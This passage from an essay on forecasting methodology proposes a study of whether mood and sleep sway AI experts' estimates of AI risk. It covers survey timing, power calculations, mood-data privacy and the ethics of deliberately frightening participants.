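Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, confirmed this with 1.2 million guesses by customers of a Dutch casino chain, who competed to estimate the number of objects in a large container. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, and more so when time had passed between them. But averaging a great many guesses by one person was barely better than averaging two guesses by different people.

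Both studies were about quantities with known answers, so we have to assume that their results also hold for probabilities. Asking again later also gives a mood time to pass. A week is a reasonable gap, since it is long enough for most moods and the effects of most bad nights to pass, but usually short enough that the evidence hasn't changed much. Organisers should ask experts what relevant news they have read in between.

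Experts must give their second answer without seeing their first. Saeri and colleagues filled in each expert's earlier answers on the form for the next round, which saved experts time. But an expert who sees her old number will probably leave it alone unless she has a reason to change it, and any effect of her mood in September will then persist in November. Pre-filling the form makes sense when the aim is to see how arguments change people's minds, but the resulting answers can't be used to measure occasion noise.

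The Forecasting Research Institute plans to repeat some of its questions every year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that repeated surveys of the same people may help distinguish real changes of opinion from noise. On its own, a one-year gap is far too long for this, because so much happens in AI in that time. Asking a random tenth of the panel to answer one question again after a week would measure the noise much better.

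### A study of AI experts

These precautions would not measure how much mood and sleep affect estimates of AI risk. A study could do this without making anyone anxious, by comparing the estimates experts give on good and bad days.

The organisers would recruit several hundred experts for four surveys over a year. For each survey, they would assign each expert a random date within a four-week window and allow two days to answer. The analysis should use the assigned date, even for experts who answer late, because worried or exhausted experts may be more likely to put the survey off.

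Each survey would take about half an hour and have three kinds of question:

- **AI risk and timelines.** These would have the same wording every time, and the form would not show the expert her earlier answers.
- **Unrelated dangers.** An example is the chance that an earthquake kills more than 1,000 people in the next three months.
- **AI questions that resolve soon.** An example is whether any model will pass a given score on a given test within three months.

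After giving their estimates, experts would spend a minute or two reporting how anxious, cheerful and angry they felt, how long they slept the night before and on a typical night that week, and what AI news they had read. Asking about mood first could change the estimates, because people may discount a feeling once someone has drawn attention to it. But half an hour of thinking about catastrophe may make people anxious, which would affect their answers about mood if those questions come last. As a check, a random quarter of the experts could answer the mood questions first. The sleep questions don't have this problem.

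If an AI system causes a serious incident during one of the windows, chance will have determined which experts answered before it and which answered after. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference between their average estimates would be an effect of the incident, through fear, information, or both. The other questions help to separate fear from information, because an AI incident is no evidence about earthquakes. If the earthquake estimates also rise, the most likely cause is fear. A rise that is limited to AI and persists in the next survey looks more like learning, while one that fades without any reassuring news looks more like fear. None of these signs is decisive. For example, fear of AI could affect only estimates about AI, and people can forget good evidence.

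Sleep is easier to study, because the cause of a bad night, such as a noisy neighbour or a sick child, is often unrelated to AI. The researchers would compare each expert's answers after good and bad nights, and also compare experts who answered on the same day and so had access to the same news. They would have to exclude people who lost sleep worrying about AI. If lack of sleep makes people give too little weight to evidence, tired experts' estimates should also change less after important news than rested experts' estimates.

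The questions that resolve soon would show whether anxious or tired experts are less accurate, which a difference in estimates alone can't show. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. If anxious experts expect faster progress, they may be more accurate on these questions, but that wouldn't show that their estimates of catastrophe are better.

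Forecasts by AI models could provide another comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that combines the forecasts of four leading models. In September 2026, their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 6%, compared with 2% from the institute's experts a few months earlier. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models search for news and make new forecasts every week. They don't get tired, so if experts' estimates jumped after an incident and the models' hardly moved, emotion would be one possible reason. But the models might have underreacted, and they learned from text written by people, some of them frightened, so the comparison couldn't settle whether emotion was the cause.

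### How many experts it would take

The number of experts depends on the size of the effect. Researchers usually want 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is real, and they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number needed in each is about:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people:

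| Difference to detect | An estimate of 10% becomes | Experts per group | Experts per group, using earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | 175 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 393 | 142 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 1,570 | 566 |

The percentages again assume a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. The effect in the top row is roughly the average found in experiments that induced fear. The true effect in experts on ordinary days is probably smaller, because few of them will be as frightened as people who have just watched a horror film. A study that can only detect effects of 0.3 or more may therefore well find nothing.

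The last column shows how much repeated surveys reduce the sample size needed. Most of the variation in a single survey comes from lasting disagreements between experts, which have nothing to do with mood. Researchers can remove much of this variation if they know each expert's previous answer. When the correlation between earlier and current answers is *r*, the sample size needed is multiplied by 1 − *r*². The table assumes a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess, and this reduces the numbers by 64%.

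Existing panels are just about large enough. The people who answered the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated question could be split into two groups of 132, enough to detect a difference as small as 0.34 standard deviations, or 0.21 using their earlier answers. The panel of Saeri and colleagues would be less suitable because experts rated only the risks they knew, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Even for the risk with the most raters, two groups of about 81 could detect only differences of at least 0.44 standard deviations without earlier answers.

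The organisers should recruit more people than they need, because some will probably drop out. The institute's panel lost 23% of its experts between the first survey and the second, and 21% of the participants in the Delphi study didn't finish all three rounds. The timing of an incident can also increase the number needed. If one happens a fifth of the way through a survey window, only a fifth of the experts will have answered before it, and detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 545 experts in total, instead of the 350 needed if it happened halfway through. Pooling several incidents over the year would help, and would reduce the risk of drawing a general conclusion from one unusual week.

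### Privacy and the case against frightening people

An expert's answers about her anxiety and sleep are health information and could harm her if they leaked. Her employer might wonder whether an anxious researcher can do her job. Her opponents could quote her anxiety score to discredit her estimate.

Removing names isn't enough to keep experts anonymous in such a small field. Only nine participants in the Delphi study worked at leading AI companies. If a public data set listed each person's type of employer, region, gender and mood, colleagues could probably identify some of them. The researchers should therefore store mood answers separately from names, publish them only as averages over large groups, and let experts skip any of these questions. They should also promise not to weight anyone's estimate by mood.

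An experiment that frightened a random half of the experts would give clearer evidence about cause, but it would be hard to justify. Many people in this field already report worry and burnout. Governments and journalists use the estimates, so researchers would be spreading numbers they had distorted on purpose, unless they kept the results out of every published forecast. An expert who learned that researchers had manipulated her might refuse to take part in another survey. And a frightening film about something other than AI would show only the effect of incidental fear, which psychologists have already studied in thousands of other people.

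Researchers could instead try to make people calmer. They might randomly assign experts to spend ten minutes before answering on either a calming activity, such as a breathing exercise or a walk, or a neutral one, such as sorting photographs, with half in each group. If the calmer group gave lower estimates of both AI risk and unrelated dangers, this would suggest that everyday anxiety raises both. This would be a weaker test than frightening people, because a walk may not calm them much, so it would need the larger numbers in the table. However, it is unlikely to do anything worse than waste ten minutes of some experts' time.
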